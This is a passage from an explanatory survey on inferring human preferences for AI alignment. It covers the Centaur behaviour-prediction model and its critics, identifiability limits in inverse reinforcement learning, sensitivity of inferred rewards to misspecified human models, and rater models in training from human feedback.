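A model can learn about one game from eighteen building sessions. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to model human behaviour in general. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by 60,092 participants. To build their model, Centaur, they fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened so far in the experiment.

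Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the actual choices of participants it had not trained on, compared with 57% for specialised cognitive models and 56% for Llama without fine-tuning. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices better than Llama in experiments unlike any in its training data, including a test of logical reasoning.

The comparison with the specialised models was somewhat uneven. In *Centaur*, an earlier version of the paper, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) explain that they fitted one set of parameters per cognitive model to all the training participants together. Centaur can use a new participant's earlier choices to adjust to that person. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that this puts the specialised models at a disadvantage, because researchers normally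 fit them to each individual.

Namazova and colleagues also showed that Centaur can predict people well without behaving like them. One test is a game with two slot machines. One machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the rates swap after 50 rounds. Suppose a player starts on the better machine and changes once, shortly after the swap. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be wrong once in 100 rounds, but if it plays the game itself, it will never change machines. Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted choices in the game better than Llama did, but when it played, it adapted less to the swap, and in some runs not at all.

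The choices in that test came from a simulated learner, but Centaur also differed from real people in a game that was part of its training. People explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had reported that in the same game Centaur scored about as well as people (54.1 against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. The two teams looked at different statistics, and a model could match people's averages while missing how their behaviour changes with the situation. Capturing those changes matters more for preference inference, because the observer learns from how choices change when the options or their consequences do.

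### Whether Centaur follows the task

Other critics doubt that Centaur responds to the meaning of its instructions. Liu and Ding (2025) tested this in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, they inserted the instruction "Please choose option A" into multiple-choice questions from Centaur's training. Ding attributes Centaur's high scores to overfitting. If the training and test data contain the same shortcuts, a model can do well on both without understanding the questions. Xie and Zhu (2025) raise a similar concern in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*.

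Critics in a news story in Science (2025) noted that Centaur can recall far more digits than a person and react faster than any person could. An observer using a human model with such a good memory could mistake ordinary forgetting for a preference. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts well but questions whether this shows human-like thinking. A human model used to infer preferences has to predict how a person's behaviour would change if they wanted something else, but it doesn't have to think like a person.

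None of the tests of Centaur checked this, and its design makes it hard to check. An observer needs the probability of a behaviour given a reward, but Centaur takes a description of the experiment and the choices so far, with no separate input for what the person wants. The observer could write different rewards into the description and see which makes the observed choices most likely. That would work only if Centaur responded to the description as a person with that reward would, and Liu and Ding argue that it may not.

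### Language models as simulated people

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a more direct version for training chatbots. A language model, possibly fine-tuned on real conversations, would be given a task and act as a person who wants help with it. An assistant would train with this simulated user without being told the task, and a second language model would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The simulated user is a human model of the right form because it starts from a known goal. The proposal is untested, and the assistant would learn to interpret people only as well as the language model imitates them.

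Other researchers simulate particular individuals. *The AI interviewer* describes work by Park and colleagues, who built more than 1,000 agents from interviews with real people. The agents reproduced their subjects' answers to a large social survey nearly as reliably as the subjects did two weeks later. This falls short of recovering preferences, because the agents predict what people say about their attitudes, and an agent that copies someone's answers perfectly will also copy any mistakes in them. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) suggests that models such as Centaur could simulate people with a given age and psychological profile, and adds that researchers must keep checking the results against new human data. In 2024 Binz and colleagues said that their data neglected individual differences and came mostly from Western, educated and wealthy populations, which are serious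 gaps for anyone who wants to know what a particular person values.

### Using simulated people to find a theory

The best recent defence of Centaur, *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026), uses it for a narrower task, the search for explicit theories of how people choose between two products with up to five ratings each. Language-model agents designed experiments to separate two rival theories, ran them on Centaur, and rewrote whichever theory fitted worse. After 25 rounds, the researchers tested the two surviving theories on ten experiments with real people. The theories' predictions of how often people chose each product were typically off by 14 and 18 percentage points, compared with 33 and 40 for the two textbook rules the search started from. Theories from the same search with real participants in place of Centaur were off by about 13 points,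 but they had an advantage because they were developed on those ten experiments.

Jagadish and colleagues argue that this can work with an imperfect simulator, because choosing between theories requires less accuracy than estimating a quantity. Centaur only has to be right about the behaviour that distinguishes the theories. They recommend switching to real people when the theories become similar or the experiments move away from Centaur's training data. Inferring how much someone values something means estimating a quantity, so their argument supports using Centaur to find a human model but not to measure a person's preferences. The experiments also supplied the reliability of each rating, which the theories used as an input.

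An explicit theory has parameters that an observer can fit to a person's choices, but it may not be clear what those parameters mean. Binz and colleagues used Centaur to improve a formula for choices between products that four experts had rated as good or bad. The final formula fitted people as well as Centaur did. It describes them as mixing two rules of thumb, one that counts the good ratings and one that gives most weight to the most reliable expert:

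P(A) ∝ exp(β Σ wᵢxᵢ), where w = σ(1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125) + (1 − σ)(1, 1, 1, 1)

Here xᵢ is 1 if expert i rated product A as good and 0 otherwise, and σ sets the mix of the two rules. At σ = 0.5 the weights are 1, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.56. But the model with these weights is also the Boltzmann-rational model of someone who cares about the four ratings in those proportions. The choices fit both descriptions equally well, but only the first treats the weights as a shortcut that might differ from what the person wants.

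## Whether behaviour can separate a bias from a preference

Every method so far has needed something besides behaviour, such as a named bias, a search procedure, tasks with known rewards, or the assumption that people come close to getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that some such addition is unavoidable. They assume an observer who knows how the environment works and what the person would do in every situation, so further watching would teach the observer nothing. The observer must still split this behaviour into a reward and a planner, knowing nothing in advance about either.

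### Any reward fits any behaviour

A person's behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward, because every reward can be paired with a planner that produces that behaviour regardless of the reward it is given.

A planner that ignores the reward hardly counts as planning, so this result may look like a technicality. But there is also a construction in which the planner does respond to the reward. Suppose planner p and reward R fit the behaviour. Define −p as the planner that treats any reward the way p would treat its negative. Then

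(−p)(−R) = p(R)

A person who pursues R competently therefore behaves exactly like a person who wants the opposite and fails to get it just as reliably. In the example of the snack and the meal, the account without discounting had a snack worth 2, a meal worth 0.61 and β = 1. If instead the snack is worth −2, the meal −0.61 and β = −1, so that worse options are more likely, the person still takes the snack 80% of the time. The two accounts give the same probabilities in every other situation too. Multiplying β and every reward by −1 reverses the preferences, whereas doubling β and halving every reward only changed their scale.

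An assistant can't protect itself by acting cautiously either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem that, whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward is at least half the largest possible loss. For example, suppose one of two options is worth 1 and the other −1, and the assistant doesn't know which. Choosing the wrong option gives the largest loss, 2, and tossing a coin loses 1 on average.

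### Whether simplicity can choose

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They then describe three absurd pairs that are very simple by this measure:

| Planner | Reward | What an assistant would do if it trusted the reward |
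|---|---|---|
| Produces the person's behaviour whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Nothing in particular |
| Takes the action that pays most immediately | 1 for whatever the person would do anyway, 0 for anything else | Keep the person doing exactly what they do now |
| Takes the action that pays least immediately | −1 for whatever the person would do anyway, 0 for anything else | Get the person to do anything else |

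If a planner and reward fit the behaviour, running the planner on the reward produces that behaviour, so the pair can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each pair in the table needs only a program for the behaviour and a few extra lines, so all three are nearly as simple as a fitting pair can be. This step assumes a programming language that can express operations such as "take the largest" briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the right pair is a single character, but only if they already knew the right pair.

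The argument also works only if the pair that people would consider reasonable is more complex than these. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and centuries of work have not produced a simple rule for it.

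This is the weakest step. The reasonable pair may be very complex, but so is human behaviour, and the step depends on which is more complex. If people really do pursue wants through flawed reasoning, describing those wants and flaws might be the shortest way to describe what they do, just as the laws of physics and a starting state might be the shortest description of everything that happens. On the other hand, there was no evolutionary pressure for brains to have a separate reward and planner, so the shortest program may contain neither.

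Even if this step fails, the reversed pair remains a problem. A program that takes the lowest value is no longer than one that takes the highest, and changing the sign of the reward adds almost no length. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that also penalising slow programs would not make the approach work.

### Why better prediction is not enough

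Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, reached a similar conclusion in a 2015 essay. He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy goal inference problem" is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano thought that even this problem was far from solved.

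A model that predicts a person's behaviour perfectly also reproduces their mistakes. To do better than the person, an assistant needs a model of those mistakes to work out which parts of the behaviour to discard. Accurate predictions of behaviour can't show whether the model of mistakes is right.

Christiano made an exception for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people are nearly rational and a simple model of error is about right. Most of the successful experiments described so far involve tasks like this. For broader tasks, such as designing a city or running a company, Christiano suspected that progress in cognitive science might show that the question of what people really want is not well defined.

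### What more varied behaviour can settle

If the observer already knows the planner, more varied behaviour helps a great deal. The main ambiguity left is potential shaping, which attaches a number Φ to each state and changes the reward to

R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)]

For example, a reward might add 5 for entering a shop and subtract 5 for leaving it. Without discounting, the two cancel over a whole trip, so the person's choices don't change. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no amount of data from a Boltzmann-rational person in one environment removes this ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions.

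A second environment can remove this ambiguity, because added rewards that cancel out in one environment may not cancel out in another. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the exact condition under which experts' behaviour in two environments reveals the reward up to a constant. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that sufficiently different environments can make the inferred reward usable in new settings even when they don't fully identify the true one. But these guarantees are fragile. The 2024 paper constructs a case that meets its condition, yet both experts look almost optimal under the negative of their true reward. An observer who can fit the reward only approximately might learn the negative, which does badly in a new environment.

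Observing different kinds of people can also help. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) proves that watching less skilled people alongside an optimal one can greatly reduce the ambiguity, but the observer has to know which one is optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies experts who discount the future at different rates. In a toy problem with two experts, every pair of discount rates tested had a reward that reproduced their behaviour, and about 40% of these rewards did badly on new tasks. In the paper's other problems, only the true discount rates fitted the experts' behaviour.

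Knowing a person's bias is not enough to infer their preferences if the data come from a single environment. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* describes someone who can join a gym (utility −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (+30). The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so a naive discounter joins. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home without exercising.

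A very different reward fits the same behaviour. Suppose the person gets 1 from owning a membership and −1 from exercising, which brings no benefit. Joining is again worth 1 more than staying at home, and exercising 1 less than leaving. With β = 1, both rewards predict that the person joins 73% of the time and, once there, exercises 27% of the time. Without discounting, the person would gain 13 by joining and exercising under the first reward, but under the second they should join and never exercise. The paper proves that this kind of ambiguity arises in almost any single environment. Here, asking the person to commit to a workout one step in advance could resolve it, since the first reward predicts that they would agree 88% of the time and the second 38%.

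Putting the meal right beside the snack is a similar test. The account without discounting predicts that the person will then take the snack 80% of the time, so a rate of only 5% would rule it out.

The account in which value halves with each step can still be read in two ways. Delay may distort the person's judgement of a meal that is worth 4.9 all along, or the person may want food soon, so that a meal three steps away is worth only 0.61 to them. The first reading puts the discounting in the planner and the second puts it in the reward, but they predict the same choices in every arrangement. An assistant that could steer the person past the snack should do so only under the first reading. More varied data can rule out wrong accounts of how people choose, but they can't show whether wanting the snack now is an error or a preference. This problem is more serious than the absurd pairs, because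 sensible people could accept either reading.

### Assumptions an observer could add

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that they can't get from behaviour. Assuming that people are roughly competent is enough to reject the reversed pair, but not to choose between the two readings of the snack. Training a planner on tasks with known rewards has a related limit, since whoever says what the person wanted in those tasks thereby decides what counts as a mistake.

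Chan and colleagues point out that asking people what they want still requires assumptions, because their answers may be biased too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's statements about their own values change with the order of the questions. In another study, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational in a puzzle about gambles after researchers argued for one answer. Asking is still useful, because it is easier to assume that people are mostly honest and know themselves fairly well than to list all their biases.

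People infer each other's preferences every day, and their inferences often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Whether these assumptions are innate or cultural, an AI system could learn them from people's judgements about one another. It would also learn any errors in those judgements, and would have to choose between judgements that conflict. One study, for example, found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

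The reasoning behind a choice is another source of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling Bob's bet in a poker game when she has a very strong hand. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites here, and only the calculation behind the call would tell them apart. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says such evidence can fit within the philosopher David Lewis's account of how to work out someone's beliefs and desires from the physical facts about them. The observer would still have to know which process in Alice's brain represents the cards and which represents Bob, so part of the interpretive problem remains.

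### Which of two conflicting choices counts

Economists face the same problem when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) consider someone who chooses one option in advance and the other on the spot. Some would trust the earlier choice because temptation influenced it less. Others would trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel argue that choices alone can't settle this. Letting the person decide which choice should count doesn't help, because they would have to decide in advance, and whether to trust decisions made in advance is the question.

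They accept the ambiguity, and rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose the hyperbolic discounter from earlier, with k = 1, can have $110 on day 31 or a smaller sum on day 30, and can choose at any time in the 30 days before the smaller sum is due. The person always prefers the $110 to $50, and $108 to the $110. But their choice switches from the $110 to $100 as day 30 approaches, so the criterion doesn't rank those two.

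This is a cautious rule for an assistant because it never overrules a consistent choice, but it often gives no answer. Bernheim and Rangel note that, in a common model of present bias, the rule may be informative about short-term procrastination but not about saving for retirement. Strictly applied, it would also give no ranking for a Boltzmann-rational person, who chooses each option some of the time.

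To settle more cases, Bernheim and Rangel would set aside choices made by people who misunderstood their options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look the wrong way, and evidence about where they were looking can show that they missed the traffic. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) applies a similarly narrow standard to AI systems, which should not worsen factual errors that shape people's preferences but are allowed to help correct them. By this standard, walking to a noodle shop without knowing it has closed is a mistake, but giving in to a doughnut is a mistake only if the person has misunderstood something about it.

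Many behavioural economists try to work out what a person would choose with perfect information, attention and self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this assumes a rational agent inside the person, with complete preferences that psychology merely obstructs. They cite an experiment in which workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, picked more unhealthy snacks than those who chose after lunch, even for the same delivery time. In another experiment, students valued a mug at $7.12 if they already owned it and at $3.12 if they were choosing between the mug and money. The choices in each experiment look inconsistent, but they don't show which snack or price is the right one.

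Infante and colleagues then imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. They suppose he has unlimited attention, information, reasoning ability and self-control. If nothing Joe knows makes either option better overall, he can still follow the display without making an error in reasoning. This is a problem for bounded-planning models too, because removing every limit on someone's thinking may not reveal a stable preference. They accept that some choices are clear mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical energy, but those options can be ranked objectively by price, and there is no similar ranking for cake and fruit.

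*The econ within or the econ above* defends the approach by replacing the hidden agent with structural rationality, the requirement that a person's attitudes fit together. This avoids the doubtful psychology, but coherence alone wouldn't show which of the two mug prices to keep.

Other philosophical replies question whether to look for a reward function at all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects to treating preferences as basic, either in explaining people or in deciding what AI should do. On that view, an assistant would need to know why someone wants the meal as well as how often they choose it. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) uses Occam's razor to argue that people have no underlying utility function. In its account, people act by completing patterns learned from their social surroundings, and a preference is just the most probable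 completion in a given context. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's first absurd pair, which accounts for the behaviour with a reward of zero. The theory may explain behaviour well, but an assistant that accepted it would still need another basis for deciding whether to bring the snack or the meal.

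## Whether a more accurate human model gives a more accurate reward

Even after an observer has settled what counts as a mistake, the human model will be wrong in places, because nobody can describe exactly how people go wrong. Researchers call this misspecification. If slight misspecification causes only small errors in the inferred reward, better psychology should improve the inference. If it can cause large errors, a nearly correct model may be no safer than a crude one.

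### Good predictions from a wrong model

*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) describes someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99% of the days correctly. An observer who understands the goal could predict all of them, but only if the rest of their model of the person is nearly perfect.

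For example, suppose the first observer gives the boring task a probability of 99% every day. The second is certain about day 100 but expects the person to skip work on 10% of the other days. The total log loss is 5.6 for the first observer and 10.4 for the second, so the second predicts worse despite being right about what the person wants. To predict better than the first, the second observer would have to expect skipped work on fewer than about 5.5% of those other days.

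One reply is that people who work towards a goal do the task differently from people who enjoy it, so understanding the goal should improve detailed predictions. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable but point to a precedent in language modelling. Linguists describe sentences as trees, yet models that treated text as a sequence of words predicted the next word better than models built on trees.

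The mistake becomes clear when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal opens up, the first observer still expects the person to continue the boring task. But most available data are short records of many people, and these records rarely show a long plan from beginning to end.

Steinhardt and Evans also simulated an observer watching Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work and does it on the last day. A standard observer, who assumed random error of unknown size, was very confident after six days that the work mattered less to her than the effort it took. When she did the work, this observer attributed the whole sequence to random error and returned roughly to its starting estimate. An observer who allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that the work mattered less to her than the effort.

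### A guarantee and an exception

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, tried to bound the error in the reward by the error in the human model. They measured the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log[p(a)/q(a)]

Here p(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, and q(a) is the human model's estimate of that probability. The divergence is the extra log loss from predicting with q when p is the true distribution. If someone takes a snack 80% of the time and the model predicts 70%, the divergence is 0.026.

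Both probabilities are calculated from the person's true reward, so this test is stricter than the one in the 99-day example, where the observer could choose a false reward to make the predictions fit.

Hong and colleagues' first main theorem shows that a nearly correct human model can still lead to a large error in the inferred reward. It applies when actions vary continuously, like the pressure on a pedal. For any human model and any dataset, there is a possible person who differs from the model by as little as you like, and for whom every observed action was the most likely one, but whose reward the observer gets badly wrong. The theorem puts the squared error above half its largest possible value. The proof supports only a quarter, because a guess in the middle of the range can't have a larger squared error than that, but this is still a large error.

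In their example, a person picks a number a between 0 and 1. The reward is a^θ(1 − a)^(1−θ), so people with θ near 0 like low numbers and people with θ near 1 like high ones. An observer who assumes Boltzmann-rationality sees the person pick 1 and infers that θ is near 1. But if people with θ below 0.001 are about a billion times more likely than the Boltzmann model predicts to pick from a tiny interval around 1, picking 1 is overwhelming evidence that θ is near 0. If the interval starts half a trillionth below 1, these people pick from it only about three times in 10,000, and the divergence is about 0.006.

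This works because the theorem takes the data as given and then constructs a hypothetical person to fit them. Someone with the quirk would almost never make the misleading choice, so the quirk would barely increase the observer's average error.

The second theorem covers that average. If θ̃ is the inferred reward and θ* the true one, then

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × E[D(true behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour)]

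The average on the left is over datasets, and the one on the right is over the situations the person encounters. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. For both the real person and the model, the log of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, must curve downwards by at least c everywhere.

Hong and colleagues found a simple exception to the natural-sounding assumption that, roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as θ rises can't become attractive again later. In a three-by-three grid, going up from the centre was the best move when θ was below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

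The theorem's limit on the error depends heavily on c. Suppose a snack is worth 0.85 more than a meal. The Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 then predicts that the person takes the snack 70% of the time. A habit adds 0.54 to the snack's appeal and raises this to 80%. An observer who ignores the habit infers a gap of 1.39, a squared error of 0.29. If the observer considers only gaps between 0 and 1.5, c is about 0.10 and the theorem limits the squared error to about 0.5. If the observer considers gaps up to 5, c falls to about 0.004 and the limit rises to 13, not far below the largest error possible. The limit rises because a person facing a large gap almost always makes the same choice, which reveals little about the size of the gap.

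Hong and colleagues' theorem shows that refining the human model lowers the upper bound on the error in the inferred reward. The error can still rise while staying below that bound, as in Milli and Dragan's example of a better predictor that made worse inferences. The theorem therefore doesn't support Hong and colleagues' conclusion that refinement will steadily improve the reward.

### Bounds for two biases, and the experiments

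Two corollaries limit the divergence when the person has false beliefs or is short-sighted:

False beliefs: D ≤ 2|A|R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²

Short-sightedness: D ≤ 2|A|R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

|A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. Δ is the largest total error in the person's beliefs about where an action leads, γ̃ is the discount factor the observer assumes, and γ* is the one the person uses. Both limits shrink to zero along with the bias, but they are very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the second limit is 500. A model that guessed uniformly among five actions would have a divergence of at most 1.6.

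The experiments are more informative about typical errors. In three small gridworlds, simulated people could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer point worth 1, with lava on the way and a 30% chance of slipping. The observer inferred the value of the goal. Some people underestimated the chance of slipping and others were short-sighted. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward grew more slowly than the divergence. Hong and colleagues found the same in Lunar Lander, where the observer inferred the position of the landing pad from players who misjudged their thrusters or were still learning.

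They then collected games from ten people and trained a network to imitate them. These players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The network stood in for the real person. The observer's model acted like the network with probability α and like a near-optimal player otherwise. The error in the inferred reward fell as α rose.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because at α = 1 the observer's model and the "person" were the same network. They were guaranteed to agree at that point, so the experiment could only show whether the error jumped as α approached 1. In practice, researchers trying to improve a human model don't know which changes will make it more accurate. They may add a bias that people don't have, or correct one of two errors that were cancelling out.

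### Which mistakes the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how a person may depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. They assumed an observer who knows everything the person would do. They used two standards for reliability. The weaker requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward. The stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if the best policy turns out to be unavailable.

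| Assumed human model | Departures that preserve the best policies | Departures that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the best action is still the most likely one in every state | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

In the last model, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their actions random.

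The middle row is the most useful result here because it means that the exact form of the random error hardly matters for finding the best policy. People may make more mistakes on hard problems than on easy ones, which the Boltzmann-rational model rules out, and the observer will still find the right policy as long as the right action is the most common one in every situation. A person who prefers the meal but takes the snack 80% of the time breaks this condition. By this standard, a richer model is worth having mainly when people get something wrong usually rather than just sometimes.

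### Nearly right about discounting or the world

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of where actions lead. Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that an observer who is nearly right about these things can still infer a reward that is not close to the right one. In 2022 they had supposed that such an observer would probably infer nearly the right reward.

Hong and colleagues had measured how far apart two rewards are by the ordinary distance between their parameters. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that this distance can be misleading, because it changes when a reward is rescaled and is small between a tiny reward and its exact opposite. They instead used STARC, which first removes differences that can't affect the ranking of policies and then scales both rewards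 to the same size. A STARC distance of 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically, 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders, and most unrelated pairs are near 0.5. A small STARC distance guarantees that optimising one reward loses little of the other, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies under that other reward.

By this measure, an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can leave the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 or more from the truth. The cause is again potential shaping, because added rewards that cancel out at one discount factor may not cancel out at another. Suppose someone can walk straight home or go through a shop, and the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.99. Adding 990 for entering the shop and subtracting 1,000 for leaving it one step later changes nothing at that discount factor, because 0.99 × 1,000 = 990. The observer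 therefore can't tell whether the person's reward includes these two amounts. At a discount factor of 0.98, the later loss counts for only 980, so the two amounts add 10 to the value of the shop route. If the person preferred the direct route by 5, an inferred reward that included them would favour the shop by 5.

An error of 0.001 in the discount factor does the same damage if the added amounts are ten times larger. Published estimates of how steeply people discount vary widely, so much larger errors are likely.

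Errors about where actions lead cause a similar problem. Skalse and Abate imagine a grid with a slippery floor, where a step to the right goes straight or along either diagonal with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for any movement to the right. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. A step to the right averages 1 under both rewards, so a person would behave identically under either. If the floor were dry, the same step would be worth 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

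These results apply to far more human models than the three standard ones. Skalse and Abate expect the discounting result to hold for any human model with exponential discounting, so modelling people's other mistakes better would not remove the problem. They leave open whether a similar result holds for hyperbolic discounting.

They also proved that no continuous human model is safe against small errors in the observed behaviour. If someone chooses A over B 50.1% of the time, a slight error can reverse the inferred preference, which is the largest possible error under STARC. But that person is almost indifferent, so the reversal does them very little harm, and the result is less worrying than it sounds. Setting a minimum size for rewards doesn't rule such cases out, because a large reward may consist mostly of amounts that cancel out.

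### Why both results can hold

Hong and colleagues' corollary on short-sightedness, combined with their second theorem, implies that the error in the reward vanishes as the error in the discount factor does. This is compatible with the previous result, despite the apparent contradiction, because log-concavity excludes the shop example. Two rewards that differ only by amounts that cancel produce the same behaviour, so the probabilities don't curve between them, c is zero, and the theorem sets no limit on the error. Hong and colleagues assumed that the data determine a single reward, and in their experiments the only unknown was one number, so the rewards could not differ by amounts that cancel.

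Skalse and Abate object that real problems usually violate this assumption and that nobody has established when log-concavity holds. Their own results have the opposite weakness, since a single bad pair of rewards is enough to make a human model fail. The bad pair in the shop example needs entries of about 1,000 to produce a distortion of 10. If the observer had ruled out entries above 10, the same error in the discount factor could shift the comparison by only about 0.1. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward stays within the limits.

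Which result is the better guide therefore depends mostly on how flexible the reward is. If only a few well-chosen quantities are unknown, such as the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad, there is good reason to expect a better human model to give a better reward. If the reward can take almost any form, as it can in a large neural network, predicting behaviour accurately guarantees much less about the reward, and the inferred reward depends a good deal on the prior.

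Whether a more accurate human model helps also depends on where the reward will be used. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person discounts at 0.98 and the observer assumes 0.99. An assistant that plans in the same environment, using the inferred reward and the same wrong discount factor, will choose the action the person takes most often, which is the best one by the person's own standards. The error in the reward cancels the error in the discount factor, so the assistant's choices can go wrong only if someone corrects the discount factor or moves the assistant to a different environment.

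*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about ambiguity in the reward. With a correct human model, this ambiguity does no harm in the environment where the observer collected the data, even from a different starting point. But the inferred reward is not guaranteed to work if actions have different effects or the future counts for more or less. So part of the apparent sensitivity to a bad human model comes from ambiguity that remains even with a perfect one, and the way to reduce that ambiguity is to collect data from more varied environments.

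Hong and colleagues chose to measure the distance between rewards because some new environment can always magnify a small difference between two rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about transfer, but its argument requires that some reward near the true one explain the person's behaviour, and a strong systematic bias could mean that no such reward exists.

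### The wrong list of options

Mistakes about which options a person had are a useful test, because they are easy to make and can be compared by type. Freedman and colleagues, who gave the example of the shopper and the peanuts, simulated people choosing paths through four grids with lava, and gave the robot a wrong list of the paths the person had considered. The table shows how much true reward the robot lost on average, compared with a robot that had the right list. A negative number means the wrong list helped.

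| The robot's list | Could the person choose the best path on either list? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options the person didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options the person didn't have | No | 0.23 |
| Does both | No | 2.06 |

The first two rows mirror each other because, if the person would make the same choice from either list, swapping the person's list with the robot's turns a loss into an equal gain. When both arrangements are equally likely, the average loss is zero. The losses became serious only when the person couldn't choose the best path and the robot thought they could, as with the shopper who never noticed the cheaper peanuts.

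Freedman and colleagues also tested a more realistic error. Their simulated person took the word "goal" to mean the end of the journey, and so considered only paths that finished there. The robot's list contained one extra path, which stopped short of the goal and avoided the lava completely. Because the robot assumed the person had rejected this path, it misjudged how much they disliked lava, and the loss was 0.67.

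Here, one wrong entry in a list is a large error in the human model by Hong and colleagues' measure, because even a robot that knew the true reward would have wrongly predicted that the person would take the path that avoided the lava. The divergence is therefore a better guide to the danger than the number of false assumptions in the model.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should assume too many options rather than too few, because this makes the worst type of error less likely. That is sensible if the robot has no other information, but adding options also caused the error in the example with the goal. The averages in the table come from 24 random cases of each type, and real people don't overlook options at random. Freedman and colleagues also suggest that when a choice looks implausible, a robot could instead ask the person which options they had considered.

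## What richer models of raters have changed in training from human feedback

Most of the gains described so far come from mazes, driving simulators and small games. RLHF is a harder test because its reward model is usually a large neural network, where theory gives the least assurance. Raters also judge someone else's behaviour, so temptation and slips of the hand matter less, and what they noticed, what they believed and how they understood the question matter more.

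### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

When people compare two stretches of behaviour, RLHF usually assumes that they add up the rewards along each one. Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge by regret, meaning how far each stretch falls short of the best the agent could have done. If actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − [rewards along the way + V(end)]

where V is the total reward available from a state to an agent that acts optimally. The person tends to prefer the stretch with less regret, with the same kind of random error as in the Bradley–Terry model.

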